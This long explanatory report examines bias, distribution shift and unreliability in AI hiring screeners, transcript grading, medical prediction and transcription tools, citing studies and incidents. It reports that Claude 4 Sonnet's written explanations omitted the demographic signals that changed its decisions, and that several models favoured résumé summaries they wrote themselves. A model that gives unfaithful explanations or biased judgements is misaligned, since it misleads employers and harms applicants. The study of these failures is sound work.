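GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates was therefore

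(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later, and none of them significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models in that part of the study favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

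A model can be much more sensitive to names than its net gap indicates. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 3.0 points, but its answers differed within 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About four-fifths of these differences cancelled out between the two groups, so a fairness audit that reported only the gap would have missed them. By the reasoning above, at least 7.6 per cent of the model's decisions were wrong or inconsistent.

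These results also show that an audit can go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no measurable race or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The applications and the prompt stayed the same, so this is a change of model rather than a distribution shift.

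### Fairness instructions in realistic prompts

An employer worried about such gaps might tell the model to ignore race and gender. Earlier studies found that this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works when the prompt contains the kind of detail an employer would normally include.

The researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to signal a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. The simple prompts contained little else. The realistic prompts added the name and location of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and a description of its culture from its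 public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. For each model and type of prompt, the researchers averaged the gap in interview rates across the four instructions.

With the simple prompts, the gap between Black and white applicants was no more than about 2 percentage points for any model. Adding Meta's details raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, from 2 to 11 points. When three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had to answer only "yes" or "no", their gaps rose from almost zero to between 6 and 9 points. Each model selected more Black applicants than white ones for interviews. The gender gaps favoured women and followed a similar pattern, generally with smaller effects.

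If 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants sent in identical résumés, a gap of 11 percentage points would give the Black applicants 110 more interviews than the white applicants. An employer relying on the simple test would have expected a difference of 20.

The models, résumés and anti-bias instructions were the same in both conditions, so the added details must have caused the change. The right answer was also the same, since nothing on a company's careers page makes an applicant's name relevant. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence of a harmful shift between test and use. The instructions worked on simple prompts but not on prompts with company details, and this failure would have been silent.

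Small changes to the prompt interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, even with Meta's details in the prompt. The gap returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. An employer could have tested the version with reasoning, concluded that it was fair, and then brought back the gap by adding one sentence about high standards. The gap reached 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction.

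The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page and reran the test with the three commercial models. Those phrases were a possible explanation for the gaps, because the models may have treated them as a request to favour minority applicants.

Part of the change could also come from how strict each prompt makes the model. Suppose a model gives Black applicants slightly higher internal scores. If a prompt leads it to accept 98 per cent of white applicants, the gap in acceptance rates can't exceed 2 percentage points. A stricter prompt puts the cut-off in the middle of the range, where the same small difference in scores changes many decisions. The added details would then have exposed an existing preference instead of creating one, though the simple test would still have misled the employer.

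The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter checking the reasons for each rejection would have read about skills and experience, and would have needed to see both versions of the résumé to notice the problem.

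Removing names would not fully solve this. In another test, the researchers used résumés without names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole effect.

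Karvonen and Marks did find a correction that held up better than instructions. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The correction has three steps:

1. Run the model on generated scenarios that mention people from each of two groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that tracks race or gender.
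3. When the model screens a résumé, move its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

This correction reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1 point. It also reduced the gap in the college test, although the scenarios used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. But the method requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers could use it only on open models. Customers of a commercial model have to rely on instructions or ask the provider to make the correction.

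The "realistic" prompts were still simpler than most real ones. They typically had no detailed job description, and the résumés came from a single field. A full job description might widen or shrink the gap, so finding no gap for GPT-5.4-mini is only mildly reassuring. Gao and colleagues named the firm and its location in their prompt but didn't describe the company or ask for only the best candidates, so their result may not hold for an employer who does both.

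### When a language model wrote the résumé

Applicants can also change a screening model's inputs. Many now write or polish their résumés with language models, sometimes the same ones employers use to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours résumés it wrote.

The researchers began with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in common use. They removed each résumé's opening summary and asked a model to write a new one of typical length from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job description, and asked it to pick the stronger. They randomised the order because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

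GPT-4o chose its own summary far more often than the original. A well-written summary deserves to win, so Xu and colleagues used statistical controls for features such as length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After these controls, they put GPT-4o's bias at 82 per cent. This is the difference between two probabilities. If the model picks its own version with probability p, the bias is

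p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A bias of 82 per cent means that GPT-4o picked its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one 9 per cent. For five larger models, the bias was between 67 and 82 per cent. Smaller models had much less bias, or none.

Statistical controls can't capture everything that makes writing good, so the researchers also asked people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each consistently chose their own version, even when the human judges preferred the original. This check was small, with 18 judges who each read 30 pairs.

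When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Some of what is called "self-preference" may therefore be a general preference for the style that language models share.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the model, and the model chose four of the ten versions. Those with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Real applicants don't appear twice, so the size of the advantage in practice is uncertain.

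The researchers also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took the majority decision of the main model and two small models. The table gives the remaining bias in per cent. The last column gives the bias calculated for a version in which each small model's choice is replaced by a coin toss.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote | Two coin tosses |
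|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

If two coin tosses replaced the small models' votes, the model's own summary would need to win at least one toss when the model picked it, and both when the model rejected it. If the model picks its own summary with probability p, that summary would win with probability ¾p + ¼(1 − p), which halves the bias for any p. The small models reduced the bias somewhat more than that, but much of the reduction could have come from adding noise to the decision. Noise makes the choice between human and AI writing more even without making it any better at finding good applicants.

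The model would prefer résumés written with a language model whatever applicants did, so the preference itself is not a distribution shift. But its effect depends on how many applicants use one. It has no effect if nobody does, and can decide who gets an interview if half do. An employer that tested its screener on résumés from 2021 would have seen no sign of the preference, and the test result would have become misleading as applicants changed how they write. This change is covariate shift, because using ChatGPT does not make an applicant better or worse at the job.

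### Identical CVs with different scores

These experiments prompted a model directly, but employers usually buy a finished product. Privacy International, a UK campaign group, tested two such products in early 2026 and published the results as *Humanless Resources?* that July. The first product, Manatal, tracks and scores applicants. The second, Talenteria, scores CVs and runs automated video interviews, and it used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation at the time.

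The group created ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. Scores also varied when the group sent the same CV to a single advert ten times. Manatal was steadier with the technologist's CV, giving it 28 per cent eight times out of ten, but it gave identical copies of another CV scores of both 55 and 78 per cent.

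Distribution shift can't explain these differences, because the inputs were the same each time. A more likely cause is that language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a setting that always takes the most probable word. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI scoring "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. It has since moved to newer models and changed how it derives its criteria from the job description, so the figures may not describe the current product.

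Random variation in scores matters most near a cut-off. Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, and two of the identical legal officer applications scored below 6 while others did not. The software also applied the cut-off inconsistently, which looks like an ordinary software fault. It left those two applications unsorted instead of rejecting them, and it rejected two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

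An employer can reduce random variation by averaging several scores for each CV. If the variations are independent, averaging nine scores cuts the typical variation to a third, at a small extra cost per applicant. Averaging does not correct a consistent preference for the wrong applicants. Averaging also matters for paired tests. Someone who submitted one CV to Talenteria under two names and got 5.5 and 7.2 might conclude that the software was biased, although the CV could have received both scores under the same name.

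Rankings may be steadier than scores. Webster submitted each résumé to the AI platforms three times, in separate chats. For one résumé from an underqualified applicant, the scores from Gemini's slower, "thinking" version had a standard deviation of 29.5 per cent of their average. Yet across all the résumés, the same version ranked applicants very consistently. The résumés came from three applicants of deliberately different quality, so ranking them consistently was fairly easy and would be harder with fifty similar applicants.

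Privacy International also compared the human CVs with versions written by ChatGPT. Both products consistently scored the ChatGPT versions higher, even though these contained unfilled placeholders for details such as the applicant's degree, subject and institution. On Talenteria, the highest ChatGPT score was 3.67 points higher than the lowest human score, out of 10.

The CVs in this test differed in more than who wrote them. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the human versions as "bare-bones", while the prompt for ChatGPT included the whole job advert. The ChatGPT versions therefore repeated much of the advert's wording. Talenteria gave this as the likely reason the ChatGPT versions scored higher, and Privacy International also suggested keyword matching. Xu and colleagues kept the job advert out of their test, so keywords can't explain their result.

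Distribution shift may still play a part. When applicants had to tailor a CV by hand, a close match to the advert may have suggested relevant experience, or at least effort. Now that anyone can produce such a match in seconds with a chatbot, it is weaker evidence of either, which is a form of concept shift. To establish this, a vendor would need to compare how well its scores predicted job performance before and after applicants began using chatbots. Without that comparison, the safest reading is that the products were unreliable and rewarded copied wording.

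### From speech to score

In an automated interview like HireVue's, the scoring model receives only a transcript. If the speech recogniser mishears an unfamiliar accent, the scoring model may mark the applicant down for words they didn't say.

In a 2020 study of speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret* reports that more than 20 per cent of the clips from Black speakers had at least half the words wrong, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those from white speakers. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained the products mainly on white Americans' speech. They ran the tests in 2019, so the figures are a poor guide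 to current products.

*Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) cites error rates that HireVue published in 2022 for the outside speech recogniser it uses. The average word error rate was below 10 per cent for English speakers in the United States and between 12 and 22 per cent for non-native speakers with accents from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China. At these rates, a 150-word answer would contain on average fewer than 15 errors for a US speaker and 33 for a speaker from China. HireVue defended its choice of recogniser by saying that other services had error rates as high as 45 per cent for Chinese speakers, and put the rate for human transcribers at 5 to 10 per cent.

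Some applicants may also speak differently from the people in the scoring models' training data. In the rating studies that HireVue used to train the models, 78 per cent of applicants were from North America and only 6 per cent were from Australia and New Zealand. Sheard interviewed 23 people in Australia, most of them recruiters, and some thought that transcription errors would lower the scores of people with accents or speech impairments. Two had asked their vendor about accents and were told that the system handled them well, but were given no evidence.

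*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speech recognition errors bias automated interview scores. The researchers used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants. They transcribed each interview five ways, once by hand and four times with speech recognisers, and used the transcripts to train and test models that scored the answers. The commercial recognisers were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, which covered race, gender and whether English was the speaker's second language. But these errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores.

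Many transcription errors can have little effect on a score if they fall on uninformative words. Writing "a team" instead of "the team", for example, removes no evidence of leadership from an answer. Errors in different parts of an answer may also partly cancel out. An employer therefore can't tell from word error rates how much an applicant's score will fall, and the gap in HireVue's figures isn't evidence of a gap in its scores.

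The experiment's results may not apply to every product. Hickman and colleagues compared the models' scores with people's ratings of the same interviews. If the human raters marked down speakers with an accent, a model that reproduced their ratings would not count as biased on this measure. Training on machine transcripts might also make a model less sensitive to transcription errors. A vendor that trains on careful human transcripts and then switches to a cheap speech recogniser would introduce a new shift, which might degrade its scores more. The vendor could check by scoring the same interviews from both kinds of transcript.

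Privacy International found that scores varied even when the speaker stayed the same. Its staff read scripted answers in 16 automated interviews on Talenteria, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviews differed from one another more than the CV tests did, because the software generated different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated a question. Some of the variation in scores may therefore come from the questions, which real applicants can't control either.

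In a much more extreme case, MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that one of its journalists had answered an automated interview in German and still received an ordinary score for her English. Answers in German give no evidence about a speaker's English, so the error is clear without considering accents or human ratings. A speech recogniser set to English may turn any sounds it receives into English words, which the scoring model then rates. Checking the language of the recording would have caught the mistake, but an employer who saw only the score would have had no reason to ask for a check.

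## Records and incidents from systems in use

Companies seldom run controlled experiments on the models they use on real people. Outsiders learn about these systems mainly when a vendor lets researchers study its records, or when somebody notices a wrong output and tells a journalist. The records can cover millions of decisions, but they usually lack labels showing which decisions were correct. Incident reports often include a few clear errors but no count of correct outputs.

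### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the monoculture study mentioned earlier, is the first large study to follow applicants across many employers using one vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, screens people with online games. The study covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

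Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, it takes the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trains the model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because the average position received 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

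The pymetrics models were not general-purpose. Employers mostly shared the game data, since 12 of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Some models were also reused, with 555 covering all 1,746 positions and 42 serving more than one employer.

There may also be a task mismatch. The employer chose which employees to use as examples, presumably good ones, but some of the random players would probably have done the job just as well. A model can therefore be good at recognising people who resemble the current staff but poor at finding good workers. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not measure how often this happened.

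### A good average over bad positions

They could measure differences between racial groups. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants was

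52.5 / 58.3 ≈ 0.90

The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were 0.91 and 0.97. Researchers at pymetrics had already published similar results, none of which would prompt an investigation.

Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62 per cent. For Asian applicants the figure was 5.32 per cent. Both percentages include a correction for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions will produce. Without the correction, the share for Black applicants was 17.6 per cent.

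An invented example shows how pooling can hide the problem:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

A Black applicant for the finance job is much less likely to pass than a white one. The vendor appears to favour Black applicants in the pooled figures only because most of them applied for the job with the higher pass rate.

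The affected positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, describes the 25.87 per cent as a share of applicants. It is a share of applications in the paper, which also reports that 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.

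The choice of calculation has legal consequences. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias, and its guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers. The city's worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating the ratios, so a vendor with results like pymetrics' could pass.

Adverse impact alone is not evidence of distribution shift, or even of error, since a difference in selection rates could reflect a real difference in suitability for a particular job. But there is reason to suspect a shift here. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it did so for seven models. If the rest also passed such a check, the people in the check data must have differed somehow from those who later applied. A loose check or chance could also explain part of the result, and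 Bommasani and colleagues had no access to the development process. A vendor could settle the question by comparing each model's impact ratio on the check data with its ratio on later applicants.

### Rejected everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 per cent got no recommendation at all. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the figures would have been roughly

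0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

Reusing the game results is one likely cause. Someone who plays badly one day is judged on those results in every application for almost a year, and models that give similar weight to the same games will all tend to reject them. But accurate models would also make correlated decisions, because someone with few useful skills would fail at most employers even if each one assessed them from scratch. Independent decisions are therefore a baseline for chance, and good hiring would depart from it too.

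The researchers support their baseline with the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large US firms. The firms' rejections of those applications were close to statistically independent. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead several employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore doesn't show that real applicants would get independent decisions if employers didn't share a vendor.

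In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 models, whether or not those people had applied for the jobs. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. Under that limit, people had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

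The study is strong evidence that results can repeat across employers and that a vendor's average can hide large differences between jobs. It can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals find out which patients become ill, so researchers can calculate error rates for medical models. The best-known case is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's software manages patient records at many US hospitals. The model was built specifically to predict sepsis, but Epic sold it to hospitals that had no part in developing it.

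Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic. At the threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

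Different patients probably account for only part of that gap, because Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic's labels depended partly on when clinicians began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A developer that counts treatment as the start of the illness judges predictions by a different standard from a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors suspect anything.

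The pandemic provided clearer evidence of a shift. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because changes in its patients had led to spurious alerts. The hospital and the model had not changed, and staff could see the extra alerts.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was changing its definition of sepsis, relying less on antibiotic orders as an input, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, again using Michigan data, reported that the model did little better than chance on predictions made before clinicians showed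 signs of suspecting sepsis. Because of Epic's changes, the 2021 figures are a poor guide to its current product, but the later work strengthened the explanation that the model had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions.

### Wrong grades for trainee doctors

Few incidents are documented with error rates like these. To judge whether an incident is evidence about distribution shift, it helps to know what the organisation reused, how its data or question differed from what the model was tested on, and how the errors were discovered.

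Cortex, made by the company Thalamus, is software for reviewing applications to residency, the hospital training that US doctors do after medical school. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) arranged for every programme in its national application service to get Cortex free from July 2025, so many hospitals were using it for the first time that autumn.

Medical schools have more than 40 grading scales, which makes transcripts hard to compare. Cortex extracts an applicant's grades in up to seven core clerkships, i.e. periods of supervised work in fields such as surgery and paediatrics. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes these steps:

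1. If the transcript is a PDF with readable text, the software copies the text. If it is a scanned image, a large language model converts the image to text.
2. A small OpenAI model picks out the course names and grades.
3. The software compares each grade with those of other applicants from the same school and displays a percentile.
4. If the text is too short, or the software can't determine a grade, the reviewer sees a link to the transcript instead.

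Cortex therefore reuses a general-purpose model for a narrow job. A small misreading can greatly change the percentile a reviewer sees, because each grade is shown as the midpoint of the percentile range of the students who received it. At a school where 20 per cent of students get honours and 80 per cent pass, honours appears as the 90th percentile and a pass as the 40th. Reading "honours" as "pass" would lower the applicant's percentile by 50 points, and the lower number would look normal.

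Programmes began screening applicants on 24 September 2025. On 6 October, Thalamus said in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that people had reported wrong grades over the previous week. They could tell because the official transcript, which Cortex also displays, gave a different grade. Ten days later, in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), the company blamed text recognition of poor or misaligned scans and denied that "AI hallucination" had caused the errors.

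The company's own methodology makes that denial less clear. In it, the company says that a language model performs the text recognition on scans, and warns that such models may "fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". If a model reads a blurred "HP" as "P", one person may call it a recognition error and another a hallucination. Other descriptions of the product also conflict. The AAMC says that Cortex extracts grades by optical character recognition, while a Thalamus web page lists grade normalisation among the company's uses of AI but also says that Cortex has no AI features in use.

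### What 99.3 per cent accuracy means

To correct the errors, Thalamus ran each affected transcript through three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) and compared the results. It did the same with medical schools' evaluation letters, which also contain grades, and checked both against a set of about 20,000 grades. It then put Cortex's accuracy at over 99.3 per cent.

Three models from one company may well misread the same blurred letter in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that a grade is right. The check against 20,000 grades is much stronger evidence, provided people verified those grades and they resemble the ones reviewers see. Thalamus calls the set representative but gives no accuracy figure for the days before the correction, when the first reviewers were already working.

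Even at 99.3 per cent, errors affect more applicants than the figure may suggest. If each grade has a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of applicants with seven grades who have at least one wrong is

1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8%

If errors were independent, about one applicant in 21 would have at least one wrong grade. But they are probably not independent, because a bad scan can spoil several grades at once. In the extreme case where every affected applicant has all seven grades wrong, only 0.7 per cent of applicants are affected, but each much more severely.

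The average may also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 5 per cent of grades come from poor scans and 10 per cent of those are wrong, while only 0.2 per cent of the rest are. The overall error rate would be about 0.7 per cent. Thalamus notes that transcripts from international graduates are more likely to have low resolution, handwriting or odd orientation, so these applicants could face far more errors than the overall rate suggests. For the worst scans, Cortex shows no grade and links to the original transcript, which offers some protection.

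### Disagreement over the harm

Thalamus considers harm very unlikely. Programmes cannot filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades, and only about a tenth of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October. The company had received 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries. It says the reviewers had identified the right grade from the official documents in all 10 cases.

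The last point is weaker evidence than it appears, because people could report a wrong grade only if they had compared it with the transcript. The reported cases would therefore be ones in which somebody found the right grade, while a reviewer who trusted the display would have had nothing to report. Applicants could not check either, because they could not see what Cortex showed about them. Thalamus chose not to email them all, to avoid "unnecessary panic", and later apologised to those who would have wanted to know. It has promised a portal where applicants and schools can confirm the grades.

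Futurism quotes an editorial in the medical journal *Laryngoscope* that described "persistent errors" in Cortex that could harm both applicants and programmes. Futurism also summarises a WIRED investigation into the case of Chad Markey, a medical student with good grades and at least ten published papers. He applied to 82 programmes and got a surprising number of rejections. An autoimmune disease had forced him to take three leaves of absence, which his record listed as "voluntary", and he suspected that software was marking him down for the absences.

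Markey built a reconstruction of such a screening tool and found that it gave lower scores to applications with "voluntary" leave than to those describing the medical reason. He had no access to Cortex itself, so his result shows how a screening tool could behave, not that Cortex behaves that way, as Futurism suggests. Thalamus denies that it used an algorithm to score or rank anyone that season. Ahmed, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology*, likewise report that Cortex produces no automated rank lists, only dashboards and scorecards that reviewers fill in. Only five of the 82 programmes told WIRED that they did not use Cortex.

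Markey received ten offers after he emailed programmes directly. His emails gave them new information, a strong candidate's explanation of his illness, which might also have changed a human reviewer's mind. The offers therefore don't prove that software had held him back, although Futurism treats them as proof.

The wrong grades are well established. Distribution shift is a plausible cause, because each season brings new transcript layouts and the free offer brought many new users, but it has not been established. Thalamus says that accuracy was consistent with earlier years, which, if true, suggests that the error rate was steady and more people were now in a position to notice it. It is also unclear what a comparison with earlier years would show, because the company dates the feature to 2020 in its October posts but dates the launch of the language-model version to September 2024 in its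 methodology. Some complaints weren't about model errors. New users expected Cortex's percentiles to match those in the schools' letters, which cover a different set of students.

### Police officers and compliance officers

A hiring error at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) affected recruits' training. The agency wanted to recruit 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers took a four-week online course, and everyone else had to attend an eight-week academy course that included immigration law and handling a gun. According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), ICE used an AI tool to sort applicants into these two groups based on their résumés.

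Two unnamed officials told NBC that the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. Many recruits without police experience therefore went to field offices after only the short course. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, called the error a "technological snag" affecting about 200 hires, who then went to the academy. It said that nobody had done enforcement work without proper training, and the officials agreed that field offices give further training.

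The officials also said that the tool had flagged most new applicants, while the department said that the vast majority of new officers were experienced. Both may be right, because if most hires had police careers, a tool that flagged nearly everyone would still be right about most of them. A manager checking a few files might see nothing wrong.

The dates are uncertain. NBC says that ICE identified the mistake in "mid-fall", over a month into the recruitment drive. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* draws on NBC's report but says that ICE used the tool, and that the mistake occurred, in mid-fall. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* says that ICE identified it "late last year". By NBC's account, the error had lasted for up to a month or so before it was found, but The Independent's account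 doesn't indicate how long it lasted. None of the three explains what first made anyone suspicious.

ICE has not disclosed what kind of tool it was. A simple keyword search would make this mistake on any set of résumés, without any distribution shift. A language model could also have made it, especially with a vague prompt, but the error would be surprising in a recent model because broad training teaches the difference between a compliance officer and a police officer well. The case shows that automated screening can misroute people while appearing to work, but it is very weak evidence about general-purpose models.

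If the tool did depend on that one word, it may also have made the opposite mistake, sending sheriff's deputies or state troopers whose résumés never used "officer" to the academy for eight weeks of training they didn't need. That mistake would alarm no one, and the news reports mention no such cases.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In June 2025, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica published *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. It reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that sent the text of Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to a general-purpose language model. The prompt asked the model to identify contracts the department could do without, which the code labelled "munchable". The program flagged more than 2,000.

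ProPublica obtained the code and the list, and showed them to experts in AI and government purchasing. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth around $35,000. The US government publishes the value of its contracts, so anyone could have found the error by comparing a few entries with the public records.

The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. A long contract may give its price or explain what the service is for well after that point. The model still returned an answer in the required format, so the failure was silent, but the cause was at least partly ordinary software design. Sending the whole document or looking up the price in a database could have prevented many of the errors without changing the model.

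Task mismatch may also have contributed. Whether a hospital can do without a service depends on what its staff can do themselves and what would happen to patients if the service stopped. Contracts seldom include this information, so a model may summarise one correctly and still have no basis for judging whether the hospital needs the service. To separate the effect of task mismatch from that of the missing text, someone would need to run the same prompt on complete contracts and compare the answers with decisions by people who know the department. ProPublica's experts reviewed the code and its results, but that comparison would have been a separate study.

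ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled. It could not establish that the program's output caused each cancellation, and the department said its staff reviewed contracts before ending them. Lavingia acknowledged that the code made mistakes and said he would not advise anyone to act on its results without checking them.

### Invented sentences in medical records

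Whisper is a general speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on a huge collection of audio from the web. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (2024) that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Nabla's Whisper-based product, which transcribes and summarises consultations. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for high-stakes decisions.

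Older speech recognisers mostly get words wrong, but Whisper can also add whole sentences. It generates a transcript one piece at a time, much as a language model continues a text, so it may go on producing fluent language when the recording contains only silence or noise. An invented sentence can be harder to spot than a garbled word. In an interview transcript, it might lower an applicant's score by a few points, but in a medical record it might add a false symptom or drug.

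Allison Koenecke and her colleagues measured the problem in *Careless Whisper* (2024) by running Whisper on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the others. About 38 per cent of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long stretches without speech.

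This is some of the better evidence in these cases that unfamiliar inputs matter, because the same model processed both groups and the researchers had the audio. The effect is fairly small, though. The model also invented text in 1.2 per cent of ordinary recordings, so distribution shift does not explain most of the problem. If a consultation consisted of 50 such recordings and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one containing invented text would be 45 per cent.

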